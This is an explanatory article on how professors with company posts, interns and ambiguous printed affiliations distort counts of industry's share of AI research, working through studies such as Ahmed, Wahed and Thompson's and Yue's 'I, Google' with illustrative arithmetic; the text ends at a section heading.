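# How dual and changing affiliations affect counts of industry authorship in AI research

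## What it means to call a paper industry research

Researchers who study where artificial intelligence research comes from usually sort papers into university work and company work by the authors' affiliations. An affiliation is an organisation that an author names on the paper as a place they belong to. The researchers then calculate an industry share, which is the percentage of papers (or of authors, credit or citations) that they assign to companies. Policy writers quote such percentages when they argue over whether a few firms now control the field, and similar counts come up in disputes about who does AI safety research. But authors choose which affiliations to print, and a printed affiliation may not be the author's employer.

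It can be unclear which sector produced a paper. For example, a hypothetical paper might have three authors. The first is a doctoral student who ran the experiments during a summer internship at a company. The second works full time at that company. The third is the student's supervisor, a professor who also works one paid day a week for the company.

The employee is easy to classify. The professor has a dual affiliation, meaning that she belongs to a university and a company at the same time, whether or not the paper names both. The student belongs to a university for five years and to the company for three months, but did the work during those three months. The natural choice is to credit both sectors. A mixed paper is one whose printed affiliations include at least one university and at least one company. A single percentage for industry can't record "both", so whoever calculates it has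 to assign the paper to one sector or divide it between them.

### From title page to percentage

Whether a paper counts as industry research depends first on which affiliations its authors choose to list. A student or professor who also works at a company can list the university, the company or both. The title page does not show which organisation pays each author, or for how many days a week.

Researchers then have to turn the printed affiliations into data. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used Scopus, a commercial database of publications, because it keeps several affiliations for one author, which by their account a rival database, Microsoft Academic Graph, did not. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead used the PDF files of conference papers, on the grounds that existing databases hold mainly journal articles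 and lack records for the big AI conferences. Some affiliations stay unknown whatever the method. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, distributes the papers of unknown origin among categories such as industry-only, in proportions estimated separately for each year. Its adjusted count of industry-only papers, which is therefore partly an estimate, rises by about 105% from 2023 to 2024.

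The next step is affiliation coding, the rules for labelling each printed affiliation as university, industry or other. Ahmed and Wahed used approximate text matching, and identified lesser-known firms by words such as "ltd", "inc" and "gmbh". They and three research assistants checked the affiliations the software could not classify. Ahmed and Wahed also merged laboratories into their parent companies, so DeepMind, Google Brain and Waymo all became Google. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) matched names against a public registry of research organisations and added a list of academic words such as "university" and "college".

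Classifying people with two affiliations requires a further decision. When Liang and colleagues sorted mixed papers by who had led them, they counted a first or last author with both academic and industry affiliations as an academic. This rule decided 1,277 of 29,131 cases, a little over 4%, and the results held when they excluded those cases. The same rule would count the professor on the invented paper as an academic and leave her company post out of the data.

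A rule then combines the authors' labels into one result for the paper. Under the any-author rule, a paper counts as industry research if at least one author lists a company affiliation. Under the company-only rule, it counts only if every author is coded as belonging to a company. Lead attribution assigns the whole paper to the organisation judged to have led it. Fractional counting splits each paper's credit into shares that add up to one.

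The invented paper is industry research under the any-author rule whatever affiliations the student and the professor list, because the third author is a company employee. Under fractional counting, the company's share of the credit depends on those affiliations, even though the work is the same. If the student lists the company and the professor lists both organisations, the company receives five sixths of the credit (a third for the student, a third for the employee and a sixth for half of the professor). If the student lists the university instead, the company receives half. If the professor also leaves out her company post, it receives a third.

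If the employee were not an author, the any-author result would also depend on the ambiguous affiliations, because the paper would count as industry research only if the student or the professor named the company. Ambiguous affiliations therefore can't change the any-author result when a paper also has a clear company author, but they can when its only link to a company is a part-time professor or an intern.

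Last, somebody adds up the papers and divides by a total:

industry share of papers = papers that count as industry research / all papers in the set

The industry share of AI research depends as much on which papers are included in the total as on which are classed as industry papers. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, 74 of 1,032 papers (7.2%) list at least one industry co-author. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites a corporate-affiliated share of 19.2% among AI publications from the United States in Scopus. The share is higher still at prestigious international conferences, which publish a small part of all AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024. For the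 same year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts AI publications in computer science worldwide at about 258,000, more than twenty times as many, and most of those appeared in journals.

### Four things a company affiliation may stand for

Readers care about the label "industry" because of what it suggests about a paper. Often they take it to mean that a company pays the author's salary. They may also take it to mean that the work used the company's computers or data. Some readers are concerned that an employer may be able to delay or stop publication, and some worry that a company's commercial aims may influence which questions its researchers ask.

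Pay, control, resources and the choice of question can point to different institutions. Suppose the research for the invented paper used only a university cluster and public data, and its question came from the student's thesis plan. The company paid two of the authors for their ordinary hours and the student for a summer, and its lawyers had to clear the manuscript. Pay and control point to the company, while resources and the choice of question point to the university. Now suppose all the authors on a different paper are full-time academics, and a company gave them a grant and computing credits, proposed the topic, and kept a right to review the draft. This is a university paper under every rule based on affiliation, although the company had more say over it than over the first paper.

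Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, an essay on company power in AI research, cites the 2018 work in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then a Microsoft employee, demonstrated gender and racial bias in commercial face-recognition systems. Gebru's affiliation would make that an industry paper under the any-author rule, even though its findings went against the interests of companies selling face recognition. The essay's disclosure also lists Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among the funders of FutureTech, a research project at MIT. This funding is openly disclosed and not improper, but a coder who looked only at an MIT affiliation would miss it.

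Papers can also be classified by their funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 11% of papers at top AI conferences acknowledged company funding in 2020, and 9% did in 2022. The paper notes that these shares are lower than other estimates because it counted only acknowledged direct funding and ignored where authors worked. This method can miss papers by a company's own staff, who have little reason to acknowledge their salaries as funding.

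Resources are harder to trace. Demand from Canadian academics for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models train, has grown 25-fold on the country's national computing platform since 2013, and according to the Brookings essay the platform could recently meet only 20% of it. University researchers facing such shortages have good reason to borrow company machines, and no rule obliges them to list the company as an affiliation. Control over publication is the hardest to trace. A paper that a company blocks never reaches a conference, so it is missing from both the count of industry papers and the total.

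### The best-known count

The most familiar figures come from *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They found industry co-authors on 22% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2000 and on 38% in 2020. Both figures count every paper with at least one industry author, so about 62% of the 2020 papers had no company author that the researchers could identify. The Brookings essay specifies the field's top ten conferences and calls the papers "submitted", whereas the *Science* article refers to presentations. The *Science* wording is probably right, since rejected submissions do not normally end up in publication databases.

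The figures are old, and a share measured in 2020 may not hold for the much larger field that followed. At the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied, annual output grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Several changes could have raised the share of papers with at least one industry author from 22% to 38%. Companies may have hired more researchers who published, company staff may have written more papers with university colleagues, and professors may have taken part-time company posts and begun listing them on their papers. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

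Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson state that alternate definitions of an industry paper yield substantially similar results, and they leave the details to the article's supplement. This is plausible for the direction of the trend, but it can hardly be true of industry's share of papers under every definition. An earlier paper by Ahmed and Wahed covered 57 computer science conferences, ten of them in AI, from 2000 to 2019. An average conference in an average year had about 189 papers, of which roughly 42 had a company author and 9 came from firms with no outside collaborator. Industry's share is therefore 22% if any paper with a company author counts, and 5% if only the firm-only papers do.

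In their 2020 paper, Ahmed and Wahed also tested a different counting rule. To estimate how much the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 had raised company participation, they used the 47 non-AI conferences to predict what would have happened at the AI conferences without it, and compared the prediction with the record. Under the any-author rule, firms had about 46.6 more papers per conference per year than predicted. The estimate fell to 26.0 when they split each paper's credit equally among its authors, and each author's share equally among that author's affiliations, so that Yann LeCun's share went half to New York University and half to Facebook.

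The estimate for firms kept its sign under the split, and its fall is less dramatic than it looks. A firm with one author out of six gets a whole paper under the any-author rule and a sixth of one under the split, so the second estimate had to be smaller even if nothing was wrong with the first. For universities ranked 51st to 100th in the world, however, the split changed a gain of about 4 papers, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, into a significant loss of about 6. "Similar results" is therefore a fair description for the firms in this test but not for that group of universities.

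They also estimate that papers firms wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year above the prediction, while firm-only papers rose by about 8. Most of the growth in company participation therefore came from mixed papers, which are likely to include professors with company posts and students on internships.

### In what sense affiliation is a confound

Affiliation causes two kinds of trouble, and only one of them is confounding in the strict sense.

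A paper or author is misclassified when its label differs from the one a full employment record would give under the study's own definition. Coding the invented professor as an academic is an error if the study counts anyone on a company payroll as an industry author, but correct if it goes by main employer. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Professors who leave out their company posts lower the measured share of papers with at least one industry author, and interns who list the company raise it. If these habits stayed the same for twenty years, the measured share would be wrong but its trend would be roughly right. If they changed, because part-time posts became common or listing them became prestigious, some of the trend would come from changes in which affiliations people list.

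Comparisons between industry papers and other papers can be distorted by a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so accounts for part of the apparent effect. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) cites a finding that AI articles involving private companies receive about twice as many citations as those without. The companies' computers and data may explain some of this difference. But companies do not hire at random, and if they pick people who were already writing much-cited papers, those people would have had more citations anyway. The difference in citations would then partly reflect whom companies hire, as well as what they do for their researchers.

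Liang and colleagues modelled the logarithm of a paper's citations after three years for about 149,000 papers. Without controls, mixed teams stood at 0.263 and purely academic teams at −0.225, a gap of 0.488. After the researchers controlled for team size, field, publication year, and the authors' seniority and citation record, the values were 0.156 and −0.170, a gap of 0.326. If the logarithms are natural, the mixed teams' citation advantage fell from about 63% to about 39%. About a third of the raw gap on the logarithmic scale was associated with differences between the teams and their subjects.

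The remaining two thirds are not necessarily the effect of company involvement. The model's only measure of talent is the citation record, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for researchers who move between sectors, although most people who do research in companies trained at universities first. Holding team size and citation record constant may also remove some of the effect of company involvement, because a company's money can pay for larger teams and years of work with its computers can raise a researcher's citation record. Separating the effect of company involvement from that of talent would require following the same people before and after they join a company. When a firm gives a part-time post to a much-cited professor who lists it on her papers, the average citations of industry papers can rise even if the post doesn't change how she works.

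## Professors who also work for a company

The professor on the invented paper works one paid day a week at a company. Real professors with company posts may work there from a few days a year to four days a week, and some leave the university for a year or two. The arrangement affects how likely a professor is to name the company on a paper, and how much a reader can infer when she does.

### Split weeks, leave and advisory posts

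Some professors split their week between a university and a company. Facebook relied on this arrangement at FAIR, its AI research laboratory. When Facebook (2018) announced new FAIR hires, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote that "dual affiliation" was common across the laboratory. He and Rob Fergus divided their time between FAIR and New York University, Joelle Pineau between FAIR and McGill, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra between FAIR and Georgia Tech. LeCun compared this arrangement to how many professors of medicine, law and business work.

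Professors who also work for a company don't always split their time evenly. LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley also spent most of his time at Facebook, which described his remaining role at Berkeley as a part-time affiliation for advising students.

A professor's main job is sometimes hard to identify. Jessica Hodgins, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon, took charge of FAIR's new Pittsburgh lab in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that she would lead the lab while working part time at the university, but Carnegie Mellon announced that she would work part time for Facebook and keep her teaching and research duties. A study that classifies people by main employer would probably label her as industry based on Fortune's report and as academic based on the university's announcement.

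A professor who also works for a company can list both affiliations on every paper, or list the company only on papers written with its staff. The second practice seems common. In *I, Google*, a study of AI researchers with ties to both academia and industry, Yue (2023) reports, from discussions with people in the field, that these researchers carefully manage which projects belong to which employer and worry that the company will interfere with ideas they pursue at the university. If they choose affiliations project by project, a paper's title page can indicate which employer the work belonged to, which a CV listing both jobs would not show.

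When a professor takes leave to work for a company, the university usually keeps her post open while the company pays for her time. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, is a current example. According to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), a philosophy blog post, he had been on leave at the AI company Anthropic and was due to leave Illinois in the autumn to stay at Anthropic. He works on epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of AI, which overlap with the theoretical side of AI safety.

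A philosopher on leave from a university to work at a company could reasonably list either affiliation, or both, on a paper he finishes during the leave. He still holds his post at the university, but he does his work at the company. If he lists both, his database record looks the same as that of a professor who splits his week between the two, although he may be leaving the university permanently.

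Advisory posts are the hardest to detect from the affiliations listed on papers. A professor who advises a company for a few days a year does her research at the university and has little reason to name the company on her papers, even if it pays her well. A professor who visits a company for a summer and writes a paper there will probably name both organisations on that paper and only the university on her others. These are expectations, and practice could differ in fields or companies with firm rules on affiliations.

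### The 2018 dispute

Facebook's hiring in 2018 started an argument about whether a professor could do both jobs properly. Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two other computer scientists criticized dual affiliation in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that the arrangement harms students and holds back research and innovation.

Other critics worried about the questions company researchers ask. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggested that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network would want to know whether people who post sad things use the product longer. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that a company laboratory also has to answer to the corporation. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called the recruitment of top faculty a tragedy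 of the commons. Each company gains by hiring a professor, but all companies need the students the professor would have trained.

LeCun replied that part-time posts were meant to prevent this loss. He objected to a *New York Times* report that called the trend a "brain drain". According to GeekWire, he said Facebook had opened laboratories in cities such as Montreal, Tel Aviv and Pittsburgh so that professors could continue to do substantial research and teaching at their universities. The company also told Axios that it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty.

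Malik, who had joined FAIR that year, answered the complaint about research questions by saying that researchers there set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. LeCun told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that where university and Facebook research overlapped, an agreement let the universities do more or less what they liked with the intellectual property.

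Malik and LeCun had first-hand knowledge of the arrangement, which makes them good witnesses on whether Facebook blocked papers, but they were also describing their own employer. A researcher who feels free to choose her questions may still choose different ones when her colleagues, data and machines belong to a social network. The Axios report includes opinions from both sides on this point but no figures on what professors with two posts published.

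A similar argument took place at Princeton over a Google laboratory in the town. In *Response to Google's AI lab in Princeton endangers academic freedom*, Carter, Debenedetti and colleagues (2019) defended working with companies as long as academic freedom was preserved. The six signatories included two deans and the chair of computer science.

Access to data gave some academics another reason to accept ties to a company. In Times Higher Education's *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, Anja Bechmann of Aarhus University complained that Facebook was closing off the anonymous data that outsiders had used. Researchers who wanted data would have to work with the company directly, and she feared that it could then choose the question and the team. An affiliation acquired for this reason would be good evidence about resources, and perhaps about who chose the question, but weak evidence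 about who pays the author's salary.

The critics' remedies would have had odd effects on counts of industry research. Etzioni proposed that professors divide their time equally between the university and the company instead of giving the company 80%. Their papers would still list the same affiliations, which don't show how professors divide their time. Every critic Axios spoke to preferred that companies fund academic research through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. Professors would then list only a university, and the industry share of papers would fall even if companies spent just as much.

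### Finding professors with two posts in the records

Yue's study supplies some of the figures that the dispute lacked. He started with 82,359 papers in Scopus from 16 leading AI conferences and added their authors' other publications. He classed researchers as dual-affiliated if they listed both a university and a company on at least one paper in this combined set, and he called the year of each such paper a dual year for that researcher. He found 3,965 dual-affiliated researchers.

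The sample includes only authors who list both a university and a company on the same paper. It excludes a professor who names the company on some papers and the university on the rest. It also excludes anyone whose first year with a dual affiliation came after 2017, so professors who took their first company post in Facebook's 2018 expansion are missing.

Yue then took the journal and conference papers that these researchers published in their dual years, whatever affiliations the papers listed. He dropped papers with more than ten authors or more than two dual-affiliated authors. This left 77,847 records, each pairing one paper with one researcher. A paper with two dual-affiliated authors appears twice, so the records cover about 62,000 different papers.

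The sample excludes preprints, including Yue's opening example. Geoffrey Hinton took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google, where he and his collaborators wrote a paper on distillation, a way of making models smaller and cheaper to run while keeping their performance. A conference rejected the paper and it was never formally published, but by May 2023 it had over 14,000 citations.

In 56% of the records, no author named a company. The any-author rule would class these papers as having no industry involvement, although each has an author who named a company on another paper in the same calendar year. Yue attributes this to people leaving the company off when they work with their university team. He notes that some papers from dual years list only the researcher's university and that a smaller number list only the company.

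The 56% should not all be counted as misclassified. A study that counts anyone on a company payroll as an industry author would probably mislabel a large part of these papers, but one that classifies papers by where the work took place might label most of them correctly. A dual year covers the full calendar year, so some papers may also have appeared before the company post began or after it ended.

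Yue expects authors to under-report company ties less in AI than in the social sciences, because AI researchers see a company affiliation more as a mark of prestige than as a possible source of bias. That is a fair point about papers written at a company, but prestige clearly doesn't lead people to list the company on every paper they write.

Yue describes his researchers as employed by a university and a company simultaneously, based on the affiliations printed on their papers. The median researcher had only one dual year, and three quarters had at most two. The median number of papers naming both organisations was also one, compared with a median career total of 56 publications. These figures suggest that the method counts short visits, internships and job changes as well as long-term part-time posts, since someone who moves from a university to a company may name both on a single paper.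 Yue does not separate these cases. A long-term post could also produce only one dual year if the professor usually named one employer at a time.

At the other extreme, one researcher had 24 dual years. Researchers with many dual years account for a large share of the records, so an average over the records reflects them more than it does the typical researcher in the sample.

### Comparing papers by the same person

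Yue used the sample to separate the effect of company involvement on citations from the effect of whom companies hire. At the leading conferences, papers without company involvement received an average of 38 citations in five years, and papers with it received 115 (202% more). An appendix suggests that "with company involvement" means that companies make up more than half of a paper's affiliations, weighted by author. If so, many papers with both company and university affiliations were counted as having no company involvement.

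In the dual-affiliated researchers' records, papers involving a company averaged 41 citations, 70.8% more than the average of 24 for papers without one. Most of the original gap therefore disappears when every paper has an author with ties to both sectors. Unlike the original set of papers, though, these records also include work published outside the leading conferences.

The 70.8% figure still comes from comparing different people. For example, famous professors may write mostly with company colleagues, and less famous ones mostly with students. Yue's main method removes such differences by comparing papers by the same researcher from the same year.

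For this he needed a measure of how far a company took part in each paper. He used the share of the paper's credit that goes to companies under fractional counting. This share, the company fraction, runs from 0 (no company affiliations) to 1 (only company affiliations). Yue then estimated a model of this form:

expected citations = f(β × company fraction + researcher-year effect + controls)

The researcher-year effect is a separate constant for each researcher in each year. It accounts for whatever her papers from that year have in common, such as her ability, reputation and general interests. The controls adjust for the universities involved and her co-authors' experience. The coefficient β then measures how citations change with the company fraction among one researcher's papers from one year. The function f stands for the statistical models that Yue tried.

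To illustrate β, suppose a professor publishes four papers in one year. Two have a company fraction of 0 and receive 10 and 14 citations, an average of 12. Two have a fraction of 0.5 and receive 15 and 17, an average of 16. A company fraction 0.5 higher goes with four more citations, so β is 8 in the simplest version of the model, without controls. The model therefore predicts that a paper with only company affiliations would receive eight more citations than one with only university affiliations, although she wrote no paper of the first kind. A researcher whose papers all had the same company fraction that year would add no information about β.

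Yue illustrates the comparison with Joelle Pineau's papers from 2018. With colleagues from industry she published work on how to carry out and report experiments in reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error. With university co-authors only, she published papers on cancer treatment in mice and on the control of a smart wheelchair. (These papers illustrate the design but fall outside the citation estimates, which use 47,411 records from before 2018 so that each paper has had five years to collect citations.)

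| Comparison | How similar the researchers are | Citation advantage with company involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences | Any authors | 202% |
| Papers from dual years | All dual-affiliated, but different people | 70.8% |
| Papers by one researcher in one year | Same person, with controls for university and co-authors | 12% to 44% |

The last row gives estimates from several models, not a margin of error around one estimate. Yue divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year so that papers from different fields could be compared. Papers with company involvement had an advantage of about 12.5% in a model of the logarithm of this measure, 27% in an ordinary linear model, and just under 45% in a Poisson model, which suits counts with many low values and a few very high ones. The models disagree because a small number of heavily cited papers raise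 some estimates more than others. Papers with company involvement were also about 54% more likely to reach the top 5% of the sample.

These percentages compare papers that have only company affiliations with papers that have none, and only 5% of the records have only company affiliations. Among records with any company affiliation, the average company fraction is a little under one half, so in the logarithmic model a paper with that fraction should have an advantage of about 6%. When Yue replaced the fraction with the any-author rule, he got 5.6%. The two ways of coding therefore agree quite well on average citations, even though their headline numbers look far apart. They agree less well on the most successful papers, where the increase in a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% was statistically significant with the fraction but not with the any-author rule.

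Yue warns that the main estimate should be read as "a conditional correlation rather than an average treatment effect". A professor may take certain ideas to the company and keep others at the university, and the researcher-year effect can't remove differences between those ideas. Companies may also block some papers, which would change the set available for comparison. Yue is less careful in the abstract, writing that corporate involvement "leads to" as much as a 44% increase.

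He does argue for a causal reading of the evidence as a whole. He reasons that a professor would take her better ideas to the company only if those ideas gained more from its machines and data, which would mean that the company's resources do help. This argument is reasonable about the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it is. A professor might also take her best ideas to the company because she has more time there, or because her strongest colleagues work there.

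Yue's result weakened when he compared only papers that had appeared in the same journal or conference series. The estimate for average citations fell from 12.5% to 5.7% and was no longer statistically significant. He describes the main result as robust to this control, which seems generous, although the estimate for the top 1% of papers did hold up. The control may be too strict, since company resources could help a researcher get into a better conference. But it leaves doubt about how much company involvement adds among papers in the same journal or conference series.

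The extra citations also came disproportionately from other company papers. In the logarithmic model, citations were about 61% higher from papers with substantial company involvement and about 11% higher from all other papers. Companies may be citing work on problems they share, so citations may partly measure how useful a paper is to industry.

Papers with company affiliations also tended to be on different subjects. For the same researcher in the same year, a paper with only company affiliations was 6.8 percentage points more likely to fall under computer science than one with no company affiliation, and 2.6 points less likely to fall under medicine. Because medicine is rare in the sample, this is a relative drop of about 53%. The relative drop was 74% for biochemistry and about 10% for physics. These labels describe the journal or conference, but Yue found a similar pattern with a system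 that classifies each paper separately.

Yue attributes the pattern to companies steering research towards their commercial interests. The pattern supports DeDeo's side of the 2018 argument, but it doesn't contradict Malik. A professor who sets her own agenda in both jobs might do her medical work at the university because it has a hospital and a medical faculty. Either way, the papers on which these researchers name a company are not a random sample of their work.

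In his August 2024 CV, Yue (2024) still listed his study as a working paper in preparation for submission to the journal *Management Science*.

### Coding a professor as university, company or half of each

Researchers who count industry authors have to decide how to classify someone like Pineau. According to a profile that Yue quotes, she spent half her time on university research, had given up teaching, and tended to work on healthcare projects at McGill. Her McGill research had funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei.

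It makes the most sense to code her as a university author on the McGill papers, because the question and the colleagues came from the university and Facebook had no obvious part in the work. Yue also argues that senior AI researchers are scarce enough to negotiate the freedom to direct their university research. Liang and colleagues coded first and last authors with two affiliations as academics, which is defensible if most of them do their university research this independently. That coding fits LeCun poorly, because he gave four fifths of his time to Facebook. It also fails for papers written inside the company, where staff may need clearance from a publication committee even if they are professors.

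Coding her as a company author makes sense if the concern is conflicts of interest. A professor who earns part of her income from a company may hesitate to criticise it in any of her papers, including those she writes on university days. A small post can matter as much as a large one here, and a study would do better to look up her posts than to rely on the affiliations she lists on her papers. But the same coding would credit Facebook with her wheelchair research, for which she may have used none of its data or machines. It would also miss the companies that funded her McGill work, because she had no affiliation with them to list.

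Splitting credit equally between industry and academia matches how Pineau divided her time. Measured by time, half is too small an industry share for LeCun and too large for the hypothetical professor who works one day a week at a company. Even an equal division of time makes the split right at best on average over a year's work, because any single paper may belong almost entirely to one sector. Control over publication can't be split, since a company that can stop a paper can stop all of it.

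None of these codings can correct for an affiliation missing from the title page. Suppose a professor works one day a week for a company and writes ten papers in a year, two with its staff and eight with her students. Counting only her own affiliations, if she lists both on all ten papers, the company gets ten papers when she is coded as a company author and five when her credit is split equally. If she lists her university on all ten but the company only on the two written with its staff, the company gets two papers under the first coding and one under the second. Coding her as an academic gives the company none in either case.

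Whether the professor lists the company on all her papers or only some changes the company's total by a factor of five, while the choice between full and half credit changes it by a factor of two. If the study is meant to count papers that used company staff and machines, the correct total is two, and coding her as a company author when she lists the company gives that total as long as she lists it only on those papers. If the study is meant to count papers with an author on the company's payroll, the correct total is ten, and her selective listing causes it to miss eight of them.

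## Students, interns and research fellows

A student who writes a paper during an internship has to decide, as a professor with two posts does, which affiliations to print.

### Four ways to print an internship

A student who does research as an intern at a company can list the company, the university, or both as affiliations on the paper. The student can also list only the university and mention the internship in a footnote.

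The templates of two large machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, do not tell interns which organisation to name. ICML (2025) tells authors to number their affiliations and put all the numbers that apply after each name. Its sample page includes a fictional author with one number for a university and another for a company. He could be an intern, a professor with a part-time post or an engineer studying for a degree, and the page would look the same. The 2026 NeurIPS template suggests a footnote for further information about an author, such as an alternative address, but forbids using it to acknowledge funders. An internship is partly an alternative address and partly a source of funding.

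A program that reads only the list of affiliations will record the first three forms as printed. It will record the fourth as a university author because the company's name is in a footnote. A person reading the page would notice the internship.

Suppose an intern writes a paper with four full-time employees of the company:

| What the intern prints | Any-author rule | Company-only rule | Company's share under fractional counting |
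|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Industry | Industry | 100% |
| Both | Industry | Depends on how the study codes people with two affiliations | 90% |
| University alone | Industry | Not industry | 80% |
| University, with a footnote naming the company | Industry | Not industry, unless the coder uses the footnote | 80%, or 90% if the coder adds the company |

The four employees make the paper count as industry work under the any-author rule, whichever affiliation the intern lists. But if the intern lists a university, the paper can move from the company-only group to the mixed group. The growth in mixed papers that Ahmed and Wahed found may therefore include papers on which an intern was the only link to a university.

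The direction of the error depends on what the study is meant to measure. If it counts authors by where they did the work, and the intern did all of it at the company, naming only the company gives the right share. Naming both institutions makes the company's share ten points too low. Naming only the university makes it twenty points too low, as does mentioning the company only in a footnote that nobody reads. If the study counts authors by their main institution, naming only the university is right. The company's share is then twenty points too high when the intern names only the company and ten points too high when he names both. Naming both therefore gives an error of ten points under either definition.

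### Instructions from publishers and universities

Publishers tend to base affiliations on where the research happened. According to Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations*, the affiliations on a research article should represent the institutions that conducted, supported or approved the research. An internship can easily involve two such institutions. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2025) quotes a stricter rule from the publisher Frontiers, under which the primary affiliation is the author's institution at the time of the research. That rule is still ambiguous for interns, who are enrolled at a university while they work at a company.

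MIT tells its members to list the place where they were "working or studying" during the research, so that the work is linked to the place where most of it happened. A student who did all the research at a company would have a good case for naming the company first. But universities also want credit. The mechanical engineering department at UT Austin expects its students to name it on every publication, to acknowledge its support and publicize its achievements. A student there who named only the company would break this rule, even if the department had contributed nothing to the paper.

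In a 2021 forum thread, *Do I write my undergrad institution as my affiliation or no affiliation*, one person answered that the affiliation should be the organisation that provided the resources and support for the work, and that a joint project should list both organisations. A commenter thought instead that a company's summer intern was associated with the company because it was paying him to do its work. Both rules are sensible, but they give different affiliations for an intern who spends his evenings finishing a university project.

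For a student who has to satisfy a publisher, a department and a company, the safest choice is to list both the university and the company as affiliations. If more students do this as universities tighten their rules, the number of papers with both academic and industry affiliations will rise even if students work in the same places as before.

### What the CVs of 681 authors revealed

CVs can reveal company ties that title pages leave out. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) studied companies' presence in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They ran an automatic count over 78,187 publications and also looked up authors by hand for the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

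The researchers chose one author at random from each ACL paper, never the same person twice, which gave them 701 people. Five of the researchers searched for these people's CVs and websites, then wrote to them so they could correct the record or withdraw. Nine withdrew and the team could not reach eleven others, which left 681. Because the team drew one person per paper, an author with one coauthor was more likely to be chosen than an author with nine.

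For each person, the annotators recorded current company affiliations, job title, past company jobs, internships, and grants or awards from companies. They used a separate code, "DUAL", for anyone in academia and industry at the same time, whether the person held an official dual affiliation or just worked in two places. The results include no figure for this group, although such overlaps are often not shown on title pages. When the annotators could not tell where someone currently worked, they used the affiliation printed on the paper, so the CV method relies on printed affiliations for the people with the least information online.

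About 30% of the authors had a company affiliation, and about 37% were students. Among the students with information online, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship. The figure was 81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe. Among faculty with information online, 66% had received research funding or awards from industry. Europe was much further behind among faculty, at 38%, compared with 72% in the United States and 69% in China. Abdalla and colleagues wonder whether younger European researchers are becoming more open to company money, or more dependent on it, but they caution that one conference can't establish a trend.

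The 74% is probably too high for all student authors, because the annotators' instructions made a "yes" easier to record than a "no". Annotators who saw an internship, even on a sparse website, wrote down the company. If they saw none, they wrote "No" only when the student's record looked complete, and otherwise wrote "Unknown", which excluded the student from the percentage. If a quarter of the students had been marked "Unknown" and none of them had company ties, the share for all students would be about 56%. The 74% could also be too low, since people with many company ties may prefer not to publish a CV, as Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge.

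Annotators also agreed least about internships. As a check, another annotator repeated the work for 20 people. The two sets of notes matched exactly on current company affiliations in 85% of cases, but on the list of internships in only 43%. They matched in 71% of cases on whether someone had interned at a company at all. Most disagreements across the whole check arose because one annotator found an entry and the other did not.

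No whole number of people out of 20 gives 43% or 71%, so the internship comparison probably covered fewer than 20 people. The percentages would fit 6 and 10 people out of 14. With 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% would run from about 45% to 88%, so the check gives only a rough idea of how reliable the internship data are.

### Why a past internship does not make a paper company work

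Even a perfect list of past internships would not identify the papers that came out of them. The annotators recorded company names but no dates. A student might have finished an internship two years before starting the ACL paper, or begun one after submitting it. The 74% also includes scholarships, and a student can hold a company scholarship without working on a company project.

If a student publishes six papers during a doctorate and writes one of them as an intern, a coder who checks his CV will find a company tie whichever paper the coder starts from. Labelling all six as industry research would overcount, because a company had a part in only one. The 66% figure for faculty has the same limitation, because an award from Google some years ago doesn't make a professor's current paper Google's work. Abdalla and colleagues correctly present both figures as evidence of financial relationships.

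The CV method can also miss company work. Under the instructions, a student with no current company job counted as having no company affiliation. If his internship had ended before the annotators found his website, they recorded him as an academic even if he had written the ACL paper at the company.

Disclosures can show company ties better because authors make them for a particular paper. Under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors whose papers are accepted must list outside support for the submitted work from the 36 months before submission, including stipends and computing. They must separately list financial relationships outside the work, such as a part-time job at a company. An intern who lists only his university as his affiliation should therefore disclose the company as a source of support if the paper came from the internship, and as an outside financial relationship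 if it did not. An author who names the company as his primary affiliation need not repeat it as a competing interest. In 2022, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, asked authors to disclose any relevant employment over the same period that their affiliations did not already show.

NeurIPS also collects authors' affiliations before review. NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to keep an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, that lists all their affiliations, even consulting for one day a week. Anyone can read this career history, and the conference uses the last three years of it to find conflicts of interest. A researcher could check whether a student's listed internship overlaps with the date of a paper, but an overlap would not prove that the student wrote the paper at the company.

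These records are useful only if authors fill them in. Abdalla and colleagues found that few authors reported funding or employment in their acknowledgements, and want the field to build a central database of authors' financial relationships with companies.

### Whether to code an intern as company staff

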